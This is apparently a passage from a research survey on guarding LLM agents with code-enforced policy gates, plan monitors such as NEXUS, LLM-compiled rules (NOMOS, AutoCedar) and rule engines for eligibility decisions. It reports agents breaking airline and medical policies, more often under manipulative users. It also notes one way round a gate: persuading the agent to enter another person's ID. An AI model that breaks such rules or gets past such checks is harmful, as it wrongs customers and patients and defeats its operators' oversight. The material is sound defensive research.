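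The study began with a search for benchmarks that test whether agents are safe and secure. The search found 553 candidate papers, which yielded 80 benchmarks after screening. Of these, 49 (61%) gave the agent no safety rules and left it to common sense. One of them requires the agent to refuse to forge a passport, even though it was never told that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 (24%) set only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven contained rules precise enough to check an agent's actions against, and five were too unclear to classify.

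Unwritten rules can be inconsistent. Hong and colleagues considered reconstructing the missing rules from the way each benchmark graded answers, but found too many contradictions. In one task from a customer-management benchmark, for example, the agent should refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead qualifies "considering recent discussions", but in another it should answer almost the same question.

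They then asked which written requirements code could enforce. They took the airline policy from τ²-bench and the policy from CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars. To these they added MedAgentBench, which tests assistants that work with medical records. It has no safety policy, so they had language models write one, partly with a standard method of hazard analysis. They considered six types of check. The examples are for an airline:

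| Type of check | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation: test a call's arguments before it runs | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the user |
| Schema constraint: accept only output in a fixed format | Reject anything other than a valid tool call or a message to the user |
| User confirmation: have code, not the model, ask the user | Show a fixed confirmation request before a cancellation |
| Response template: send a fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |
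| Temporal logic: require a certain order of calls | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
| Information flow: control where data can go | Keep other passengers' details from the agent |

After removing sentences that only gave information or did not concern the agent's behaviour, they reached these results:

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable in code | Share of enforceable ones that API validation covers |
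|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 47% |

Together, 93 of 126 requirements (74%) are enforceable. Of these, 88 (95%) need only the first four types of check. The other five, all from MedAgentBench, need temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build.

The individual results range from 94% for the car assistant to 60% for medical records, where the stakes are highest. The medical figure is the least certain, because no hospital wrote those rules. All requirements are counted equally, regardless of their importance. Hong and colleagues consider the average a lower bound, since other engineers might find ways to enforce more requirements.

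The requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of its questions, and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code could enforce, which is to block the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This would exclude a customer who wrote "I want compensation".

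### Violations and task success

In their last study, Hong and colleagues ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the checks. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. To count violations when the checks weren't blocking calls, they ran the same checks in the background and recorded each call the checks would have refused. "Success" is the share of tasks the agent completed at the first attempt.

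| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no gate | Success, no gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| MedAgentBench with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the gate, violations fell to zero in every row, but only because the gate refuses exactly the calls that the study counts as violations. The more useful finding is that task success never fell, since developers often worry that checks will stop an agent from doing its job. It is less clear whether success rose. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant, but those on the 50 airline tasks are not. On MedAgentBench, an agent that wrote its own web requests and had no checks scored 0.64,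 and the gated agent's advantage over it is not significant.

Hong and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why a gate might help. When a check refused a call, the agent received an error message with the requirement and an explanation of the problem, and it often found a permitted way to finish the task. Without the check, the same agent would have made the forbidden change and stopped there. The messages plausibly explain the benefit, but Hong and colleagues did not test this, for instance by removing the reasons from them. In the purchasing experiments by Zhang and colleagues, refusals alone did not lead agents to the right bookings, so the content of the message may matter a good deal.

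On the airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%. For a further 10% of GPT-5's tasks, the method could not determine whether a violation had occurred. GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, and today's best models probably break fewer rules, so a company might reasonably ask why it should build a gate instead of waiting for better models.

Hong and colleagues answer that an average is the wrong measure when one leaked patient database or one irreversible payment can do severe damage. A cautious company needs to know whether an action is impossible, not whether it is rare. An airline that handles 10,000 requests a day with a violation rate of 0.1% would still break its own rules ten times a day. The rate with ordinary users is also a poor guide to the rate with hostile ones. GPT-5 broke a rule in 23% of the ordinary medical tasks, but in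 62% of those where the user tried to manipulate it.

Their guarantee has the same weakness as AgentCore's. To check that a ticket belongs to the user, the gate compares the owner on record with a user ID that the model enters. Six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools rely on extra arguments of this kind. If a stranger persuades the agent to enter the owner's ID, the check passes, and the study would record no violation. Verifying the user's identity with a login token would prevent this.

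### NEXUS: confirmation, revision and a risk score

A gate that can only allow or refuse actions handles borderline cases poorly. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can also ask the user to confirm a plan or send it back to the agent for revision. The monitor examines the whole plan before any tool call runs, including each intended call's arguments, permissions, costs and side effects.

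Nine fixed rules look for problems such as a missing permission, an irreversible action or an exceeded budget. An inspector searches the arguments for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious web addresses. Each finding has a severity: low, medium, high or critical. Separately, a small statistical model calculates a risk score ρ between 0 and 1. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The nine features include the number of steps, the total cost, and whether any step deletes something or cannot be undone. NEXUS then goes down this list and takes the first line that fits:

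1. Two or more critical findings: block.
2. One critical finding and ρ of at least 0.75: block.
3. One critical finding and a lower ρ: ask the user to confirm.
4. Any high-severity finding: ask the user to confirm.
5. Any medium-severity finding: ask the agent to revise the plan.
6. None of these, but ρ of at least 0.70: ask the user to confirm.
7. Otherwise: allow.

The score therefore cannot let through a plan with two critical findings, and a low score cannot give unconditional permission to a plan with one. AgentCore now allows a similar mix of rules and scores. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood rule can use a score for unsafe content or for a suspected prompt attack. The rule's threshold is fixed, but whether a given call reaches it depends on the system that produces the score.

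On 128 test plans that Hossain and colleagues generated from their own templates, NEXUS separated safe from unsafe plans with an F1 of 0.949, and the rules alone did exactly as well. (F1 combines misses and false alarms in the same way as the PM-Bench score.) Adding the score to the rules improved the choice among the four responses, raising accuracy from 0.367 to 0.641. The whole gain came from 35 plans that NEXUS correctly blocked but the rules alone would have sent to the user for confirmation. These results deserve some caution because the reported training, validation and test sets total more plans than the benchmark contains, so some of the sets may overlap.

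The score helped less in tests on other researchers' data. On R-Judge, a set of 564 records of agents at work, F1 rose from 0.849 with the rules alone to 0.861 with NEXUS. The gain amounts to seven more detections, which could be chance. On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, NEXUS and the rules alone both scored 0.591. In many pairs, both requests call for the same tools, and NEXUS cannot tell them apart because it receives the plan but not the request behind it.

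Hossain and colleagues also built a harder test of 200 plans that avoided the vocabulary of their rules. F1 was 0.881, but NEXUS chose the right response for only 43.5% of the plans. It never sent a plan back for revision. Of the 40 plans that needed revision, it sent 25 to the user for confirmation and allowed the other 15. It also interfered with 16 of the 35 plans that it should have allowed. GPT-4o, judging the same plans, did better, with an F1 of 0.956 and the right response for 55.5%. But it took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS, and it too had trouble choosing between confirmation and revision.

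## Translating a written policy into executable rules

Writing gate rules by hand requires people who know both the policy and the software. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 34 requirements of their medical policy, but they wrote checks for only 23. The benchmark already enforced one, and checking the other ten required medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Someone also has to revise the rules whenever the policy changes.

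A language model can translate a written policy into rules much faster than a person can. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) had a model translate 714 policy sentences in about 20 minutes on one local server. But the model may write a rule that is impossible to satisfy, or one that runs without error but forbids the wrong thing, and the rule engine will enforce it as strictly as a correct rule. The model may also miss a clause, which then goes unenforced.

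### The parts of a rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. Each rule has five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

Each rule has an id, a list of the tools it guards ("tools"), and a predicate that states its condition. The clause is the policy sentence the rule is based on, and the agent receives this sentence if the gate refuses its call. The type is either FORBIDDEN, which blocks a call while the predicate is true, or PRECONDITION, which blocks a call until the predicate is true.

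When all the facts are on record, many requirements work equally well as either type. The difference appears when a fact is missing. Suppose a customer must agree before the agent cancels a booking:

| What the fact store holds | FORBIDDEN while "customer has not agreed" is true | PRECONDITION: "customer has agreed" |
|---|---|---|
| The customer said yes | Allow | Allow |
| The customer said no | Block | Block |
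| Nothing about it | Allow | Block |

A prohibition with a missing fact lets the call through without any warning, so NOMOS prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation or authorisation.

The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent's claim that the customer has agreed does not change the fact store. Each confirmation covers only one attempt. In one airline conversation, the customer agreed to a booking, but the call failed because of badly formatted data. The gate refused the agent's second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. Yu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that an agent retrying by itself could depart from what the customer approved.

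### Four passes from document to rules

NOMOS compiles a policy in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. Parse: code splits the policy into clauses and notes the section each one came from.
2. Extract: a model proposes candidate rules for each clause. NOMOS runs this pass five times because the model's answers vary.
3. Resolve: code repairs or rejects defective candidates, then keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced.
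4. Materialize: code writes out the remaining rules with their clauses, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

The model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of 34 predicates across the airline, retail and telecom domains, and it may only propose blocking a call when one of the listed conditions holds. Code then determines the rule's type. In an earlier version that gave the model more freedom, some candidate rules blocked exactly the case the policy allowed. The model matches policy clauses and tools to predicates, but a person still has to define each predicate and write the code that evaluates it.

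For the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model proposed a rule blocking the flight-change tool when the cabin is basic economy. Code confirmed that the cabin predicate and the tool exist, and that the tool takes the reservation number the predicate needs. The rule passed these checks but later turned out to be too broad.

### A login rule that prevented logging in

The retail policy requires the agent to begin by authenticating the customer, which means finding the customer's user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication succeeded. The blocked tools included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so the agent could never authenticate a customer or use any tool.

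NOMOS catches this deadlock with a table of the tools that can lift each block. If T is the set of tools that a rule guards and E is the set of tools that can lift its block, the repaired rule guards

T′ = T \ E

which is every tool in T that is not also in E. The two lookups drop out, and the rule still guards tools such as order cancellation. If T′ is empty, NOMOS rejects the rule.

This is a static check, meaning it examines a rule without running it. The other static checks also compare lists of names, and none needs a language model or a theorem prover. The table shows how many candidates from the five runs had each defect.

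| Defect | Example | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that could lift it | Login needed before login | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | Approval needed to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an argument that the tool does not take | Insurance clause applied to the flight-change tool | 8 | 1 |
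| No tool can ever lift the block | Login rule for the airline, which has no login tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, and code cannot narrow it | Compensation clause applied to all tools | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

These percentages describe the model's raw output, which includes repeats of the same rule. The vote and the merging of repeats left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. To find out what the checks prevented, Yu and colleagues switched them all off for another batch of candidates. Without the checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

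A stronger model still produced faulty rules. When a frontier model extracted the airline rules, 6 of its 91 candidates referred to an argument that the tool does not take. Another required a login before any of the airline's 14 tools could be used, so it would have blocked every call. The checks also miss some deadlocks because they examine one rule at a time. If two rules each block the tool that could lift the other, both rules pass the checks.

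### A billing rule that came out backwards

The telecom policy requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". In a development version of NOMOS, this became a rule against sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Although the rule reversed the policy's meaning, it passed every static check because its predicate and tool exist and are compatible.

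NOMOS looks for such errors by replaying old transcripts. It takes conversations that the agent had without a gate, keeps those that the benchmark graded as successful, and works out which of the agent's calls the new rules would have refused. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, it calculates

refusal rate = calls the rule would refuse / all calls to that tool in successful runs

and flags the pairing if the rate reaches 90%. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 96%. The same rule also guarded the tool that restores a suspended line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to detach the rule from payment requests and leave it on the other tool.

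Replay needs no invented test cases, whereas ToolGuard tests its generated checks on examples that a model writes. But replay does need a collection of transcripts, and a successful run may still contain a call that broke the policy. The threshold for flagging a rule is also a matter of judgement. On the airline tasks, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful runs (83%), which was too low to flag it. Most refusals of this kind arose because the agent had made several changes after a single "yes". Finally, replay exposes only rules that refuse too much, so it cannot detect a clause that the model missed.

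### What the compiled rules changed

The agent in the main tests was gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google, with the policy in its prompt. The same model extracted the rules and played the customer. Yu and colleagues graded the gate with separate rules they wrote by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, because grading it with its own rules would have been circular. They applied the handwritten rules to every call that reached a tool for changing data.

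| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tools that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of these calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Runs that succeeded without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The rise in pass^1 on the airline tasks could be due to chance, but the gains in pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4 are statistically significant. Success on the retail tasks did not change significantly. Pass^1 was 42.8% when the gate used the hand-written airline rules instead of the compiled ones, so the automatic translation was no worse than the manual one on this benchmark.

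In retail, the agent made almost as many changes as before and broke far fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the gate blocked 226 attempts, and the number of calls that went through fell by two thirds. With a second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, the same airline rules raised the success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the number of such calls fell from 413 to 28. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs, out of 250 in total, therefore changed nothing. On many of these tasks the right outcome is evidently to leave the booking alone, which favours a gate that stops an agent from acting. The benefit should be smaller for an airline whose customers mostly ask for permitted changes, or for one that uses a more capable model.

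Much of the violation rate also depends on how one sentence in the policies is read. The policies require explicit confirmation before the agent updates the database, and the hand-written rules require a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover a set of changes that the agent has announced, the violation rates without a gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer. With the gate, they are 2.6% and 5.3%. The gate still lowers both rates under this reading, but it produces almost no increase in retail runs that succeed without a violation.

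Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls as well, and its judgments matched those of the hand-written rules only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements over clauses the rules covered, 43 were about how to read the confirmation clause. Another 30 were factual mistakes by the model, which in four cases classified a 23-hour-old booking as too old for the 24-hour cancellation window. Three disagreements exposed gaps in the retail rules, which the team then filled.

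Most of the remaining retail violations came from missing rules. Of the 40, 21 broke either a clause on where refunds may go or one on exchanging an item for itself, neither of which NOMOS had turned into a rule. Another 14 occurred almost entirely because the confirmation rule did not apply to the tool that changes a customer's address. NOMOS had proposed rules from only 8 of the 12 sections in the retail policy and 6 of the 8 in the airline policy.

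### Rules that work but say something else

The basic economy rule shows that a rule can misstate the policy and still pass both static checks and replay. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows the customer to keep the flights and move to a higher cabin. The same tool handles both changes, so the rule refuses both. Yu and colleagues found four wrong refusals of this kind in a sample they examined. Their hand-written rule made the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not have revealed it.

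Structural tests can miss errors of meaning, because a rule that grants too much access can still be well formed. Habib and colleagues describe an experiment with their earlier system, which extracts rules about who may see or change which records. They planted 120 errors in correct rules, each granting access to something broader than the source sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of the patient's identifier. The system's structural tests caught 11 of them (9.2%).

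Their new system adds back-translation. Code writes each extracted rule as an English sentence, and a separate call to a language model compares it with the original. If the two do not match, a person reviews the rule. Across four sets of requirements documents, the system translated 95.7% of the 714 sentences faithfully. Of the 31 sentences it got wrong, 18 stated a permission or duty that the system recorded only as a fact about what belongs to what. In 7 others it gave an obligation the wrong trigger, and in 4 it dropped a condition. Back-translation and a few simple checks flagged about 75 sentences for review, about a tenth of the total, including 26 of the 31 errors. A reviewer who read only the flagged sentences would miss the other five.

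A faithful translation can still lose its meaning if the enforcement software cannot express it. The government-built program that Habib and colleagues used to enforce their rules cannot check a condition such as "after registration closes", so a direct export would have made 98 of 715 permissions unconditional. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving those permissions out, so that the program denies them, and having the application check the conditions.

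*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system for in-car assistants in which a model compiles the policy into executable checks at the start of a conversation. If the system cannot match the action a rule requires to a valid tool call, it keeps the rule as advice. Compiled rules can also supply missing actions, which an ordinary gate cannot do. For example, when the agent proposes to turn on the air conditioning and the policy requires closing any window that is more than 20% open, the system gives the agent the exact calls to add. In a competition with 30 hidden tasks, the agent succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks, one more than the organisers' baseline. Bouchekir and colleagues note that the checks have no effect on tasks that no compiled rule covers.

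### Cedar rules for a medical records agent

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, generated Cedar rules from Hong and colleagues' medical policy. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the rules. Cedar's tools then checked them for syntax errors, unknown names, conflicts and rules that had no effect, while a second model judged whether the rules matched the policy text. Gemini used this feedback to revise the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 added more by copying restrictions from the software that Hong and colleagues had written for their agent.

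Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs and counted those in which the rules would have blocked at least one call. The table covers only runs in which the agent tried to write data, such as a new prescription.

| Recorded runs | Blocked, ordinary tasks | Blocked, hostile users |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hand-written checks | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| With the hand-written checks | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

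None of the ordinary tasks is designed to tempt the agent into breaking a rule. Some of the refusals may still be right, since an agent can order the correct drug without first getting the confirmation the policy requires. But the block rate counts refusals of permitted work as well as refusals of violations, so a single rule that refused every write would score 100% in all four cells.

The rule that fired most often blocks any write unless the session record shows that the agent restated the patient's identity and the user confirmed it. It fired 416 times, as did a companion rule that tests the same fact. That count could have come from an agent that never asked for confirmation or from software that failed to recognise the user's "yes".

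Other rules look too strict. One, copied from the agent's software, blocks any order for a medical service that states a priority other than "stat" (immediate). It fired 280 times. Another allows "stat" only if the user has asked for urgency. A routine order can satisfy both rules only by leaving the priority blank. Because this is possible, the rules do not formally contradict each other, and a test for contradictions would not catch the problem.

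Mondl and colleagues say they measured how much of the policy their rules enforce (coverage), not how useful the agent remains. To separate right refusals from wrong ones, someone would have to check each refused call against the policy. They would also need a live test, because an agent in a recorded run cannot respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to turn the protection off entirely when rules are too narrow, so the agent's usefulness matters in practice.

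### Settling the meaning before writing the code

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how often a translation matches its intent. In *AUTOCEDAR*, they tested models on policies with a known correct version. They built 200 structured specifications, used a program to turn each into a correct Cedar policy, and had a language model rewrite each specification as ordinary prose. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, then had to write the policy from the prose, using a given list of the entities and actions involved.

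A translation succeeded only if the two policies were equivalent, meaning that they permit exactly the same requests. Cedar's analysis software can prove this for all possible requests, not just a sample. GPT-6-Luna produced an equivalent policy in 132 of the 200 cases (66%) when it wrote the policy directly, and in 178 (89%) when the AutoCedar system guided it. A policy fails this test if it gives the wrong result for even one possible request, so a 66% score does not mean that a third of decisions would be wrong.

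AutoCedar settles what the policy means before the model writes it. In its main example, a musician shares an album. Under the requirements, band members may download any track, the producer may also download any track, and nobody may download a track under embargo. The word "also" could mean that the producer has separate permission, or that only a band member who is the producer may download. For each sentence, the model proposes one reading and a small Cedar condition, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects them.

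Code combines the approved conditions into a floor, the set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the set that it may allow. Here the floor contains downloads by band members and by the producer, but only of tracks that are not under embargo. If L is the floor, U the ceiling and P the set of requests that the finished policy permits, then

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

so P must contain everything in L and nothing outside U. The model writes a policy, and Cedar's software checks it against these limits. If the model forgets the embargo, the software finds a request that proves the mistake, such as the producer downloading an embargoed track, and AutoCedar tells the model to tighten the policy. The model cannot move the limits to make its policy pass.

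All 197 policies that AutoCedar completed stayed within their limits, but 19 differed from the correct version, and in each of those the limits themselves were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the floor (the requests a policy must allow) included requests that the correct policy denies, so most of the mistakes gave someone too much access. On a separate benchmark that supplies the limits, two models produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks. Current models can evidently write the rules once the meaning is precise, but establishing what a written policy means remains difficult.

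Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that their test prose is more explicit than real requirements documents, so they also tried documents for a health record system, a course registration system and a conference system, this time without supplying the list of entities and actions. AutoCedar's policies gave the right answer to 268 of 316 requests (85%), compared with 109 (34%) for direct generation. Most of AutoCedar's failures were requests that could not be expressed using its own list of entities and actions. In a study with 14 people, participants compared finished policies and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. The study did not test how well people catch a wrong reading as reviewers.

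## Letting a rule engine make the decision

A gate cannot stop an agent from wrongly telling someone that they don't qualify. When the outcome is a yes or no about someone's rights or money, a developer can have a rule engine make the decision instead of the model. The model extracts typed facts from the documents, the rule engine works out the result from those facts, and the model may then put the result into words.

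### From a letter to a decision

Simpson and colleagues wrote an imaginary law, the Spacecraft Crew Certification Act, to test how well language models apply rules. Under its flight-readiness requirement, crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

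Suppose a 60-year-old with 700 hours and no licence writes to ask for a place on an orbital mission. The case could go through these steps:

1. The program around the model asks it for the four facts that the rules need: age and flight hours as numbers, licence as yes or no, and mission as orbital or suborbital.
2. The model returns a value for each fact, along with the words in the letter that support it.
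3. Code checks that each value is of the right type and that the quoted words really occur in the letter.
4. The engine applies the rules and finds that the applicant does not meet the requirement.
5. The model writes the reply, and code checks that it states the engine's decision.

The checks on quotes and wording come from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), which catalogues thirteen ways to combine language models with rules. Most are drawn from applications of the team's own engine. In their design, rules accept a fact based on evidence that code can check, not on the model's stated confidence. The design also distinguishes four problems: a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, a judgement of "unclear", and a fact that nobody has supplied. If the program treated any of these as a "no", a technical fault would become a finding about the applicant.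 The check on wording is fairly weak because it only looks for a required word, so a reply that contains "refused" may still give the wrong reason. Handschuh and colleagues report that a model alone matched or outperformed the combination in some of their measurements.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Leaving aside the 1,000-hour rule for the moment, the requirement has the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". A truth table lists every combination:

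| A: 500 hours and a licence | B: aged 60 or over | C: orbital mission | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

As a formula, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

requirement met = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C)

The applicant has no licence, so A is false. B is true, but so is C, which makes the part in brackets false as well. The result is the fifth row of the table.

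The English sentence is easier to misread than the formula. Someone could take "unless C" as a second exemption, A ∨ B ∨ C, and conclude that applying for an orbital mission excuses a person from needing a licence. The 1,000-hour rule, on the other hand, really is a separate exemption. With D for "at least 1,000 hours", the whole requirement is

requirement met = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

so a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence meets it through D alone.

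### What a constraint solver does

Simpson and colleagues evaluate such formulas with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that make all the conditions in a set true. If such values exist, the conditions are satisfiable, and the solver returns an example. If it proves that none exist, the conditions are unsatisfiable. The solver treats each comparison, such as "age is at least 60", as a statement and tries combinations of true and false. Another component checks the arithmetic and rejects impossible combinations, such as an age that is both over 60 and under 18. Each rejection also rules out every other combination with the same contradiction, so the solver rarely has to check them all.

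When every fact about an applicant is on record, the solver can put the facts into the formula and check whether it is true or false without any search, which ordinary code could also do. A solver is more useful for questions about all possible applicants, such as whether two rules can contradict each other.

Suppose one rule exempts people aged 60 or over from flight readiness, and another requires it for everyone on an orbital mission. A developer uses the solver to search for an applicant to whom both rules apply, and it returns a 60-year-old on an orbital mission. The developer then limits the age exemption to suborbital missions and runs the search again. A mission cannot be both orbital and suborbital, so the conditions are now unsatisfiable, which proves that the two rules can never conflict.

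The same method shows when the program can stop asking questions. If an applicant has 1,200 hours, the solver looks for a combination of age, licence status and mission that would make the requirement fail. No such combination exists, so the program doesn't need to ask for those facts.

Language models have been less dependable at finding contradictions on their own. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that, in an experiment, GPT-4o struggled to detect a known inconsistency in the US tax code without an expert's guidance. It recommends testing the provisions as Prolog rules instead. Encoded rules can also help check an agency's explanations, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) does for CalFresh, California's food benefit.

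### Language models on nested exceptions

The benchmark by Simpson and colleagues has 225 scenarios in four domains. Two, knowledge of life in the UK (56 scenarios) and English language (43), are requirements of British citizenship law, which Sergot and colleagues encoded in the 1980s. The others are the spacecraft law (68) and an imaginary insurance policy for construction projects (58). The models received the text of the rules and the facts in typed form, so the benchmark tested whether they could apply rules, not whether they could read documents.

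The leading models made no mistakes on the citizenship scenarios, which include alternative routes but no exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 61 of 68 scenarios on the spacecraft law, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 62 and GPT-5.4 in all 68.

In all seven of its errors, Opus refused an eligible person. When the team ran each of these scenarios ten times, none of the 70 answers was correct, so taking a majority vote would not have helped. The repeats don't show how common such errors are, because the team repeated only scenarios that the model had already failed. One scenario involved a 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence, who is exempt because of the hours. Most of the models seem to have treated that exemption as if it depended on age.

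The team then prompted the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Opus's false refusals fell from seven to four, but it now approved 20 ineligible people, including some with 499 hours. Its accuracy dropped to 44 of 68, or 65%. GPT-5.4 made one error with the same prompt. A different prompt might do better, and Simpson and colleagues planned to test three others, including one with worked examples, but had not done so by July 2026.

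### Most of the failures disappeared within weeks

In April the team repeated the tests with the same prompt and model names. The suppliers had not announced new versions. Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. In March GPT-5.4 had missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios, including a claim on a project worth exactly £500 million, the threshold for an exception. In April it got all 58 right, along with 16 new ones.

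Simpson and colleagues conclude that a company cannot rely on an accuracy figure it measured before deployment, because the supplier may change the model without notice. Their engine's rules change only when someone revises them. They acknowledge that this only moves the uncertainty to the writing of the rules, where experts can review and test them.

That is a good reason to keep the rules outside the model, but if a language model supplies the facts, a silent change in that model can alter decisions even when the rules stay the same. A company could also avoid such changes by running its own fixed copy of an open-weight model. Some apparent changes may not come from the models. Simpson and colleagues first reported 27% for GPT-5.3 on a set of insurance scenarios, then corrected it to 64% after finding that their test software had cut off some answers. They also withdrew a result for GPT-5.4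 that they could not reproduce.

The engine answered all 225 scenarios correctly, but "correctly" means in agreement with the rules the team had encoded, which are the same rules the engine runs. For the scenarios on life in the UK, code calculated the expected answers from the encoded formula. The perfect score therefore shows that the engine executes its rules faithfully, but it is no evidence that the rules are right. An immigration solicitor on the team wrote the citizenship scenarios, but the lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance ones. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which sells the engine.

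The engine did not beat every model on the 20 harder insurance scenarios that the team wrote after the April results. Both the engine and GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got all 20 right. GPT-5.4 at its default setting, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 got 18 or 19.

### The LegalBench comparison

Simpson and colleagues also tested their system on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. This is stronger evidence because people outside the team wrote the questions and answers. It also tests the whole system, since Sonnet 4.6 read each text and filled in the facts before the engine decided. The test used 949 cases from nine tasks. The team chose three tasks because their rules, such as the definition of hearsay, combine several conditions, and picked the other six at random.

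| System | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) | All 949 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 97.0% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75.8% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 88.9% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89.9% | 59.5% | 62.7% |

The engine's lead over each model is statistically significant across all nine tasks, but its lead over the two Claude models is not significant on the random tasks alone. Its percentage margins over those two models are much wider on the chosen tasks, though the team had seen the test cases for those tasks while refining the system.

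GPT-5.4 scored low mainly because of the prompt. With LegalBench's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, it answered "yes" to almost everything on one task and was right 54% of the time. Without the examples, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the engine. The comparison also favours the engine because the team tuned the engine's guidance on other cases from each task, while the models working without the engine got standard prompts.

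A better model gains less from a rule engine. On 94 hearsay cases, adding the engine raised Sonnet's accuracy by 14 points and Opus's by 3.

### Independent tests on tax law

Researchers with no stake in Aethis have run similar comparisons on SARA, a set of tax cases based on nine sections of the US tax code, which its makers edited moderately to remove ambiguities. People had translated the sections and every case into Prolog. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used the 100 cases that ask how much tax someone owes. These are their results for GPT-5:

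| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| The model writes a program with both rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| The model writes the facts and uses hand-coded rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

The cost includes any overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on substantial underpayments, and $270 (roughly what an average American spends on filing) for each case without an answer. A program that fails to run counts as no answer, so even the method with the fewest right answers cost less than direct calculation, where nothing stopped a wrong answer. The last method also gave the model five similar cases with their correct translations, so the hand-coded rules may not fully explain its results.

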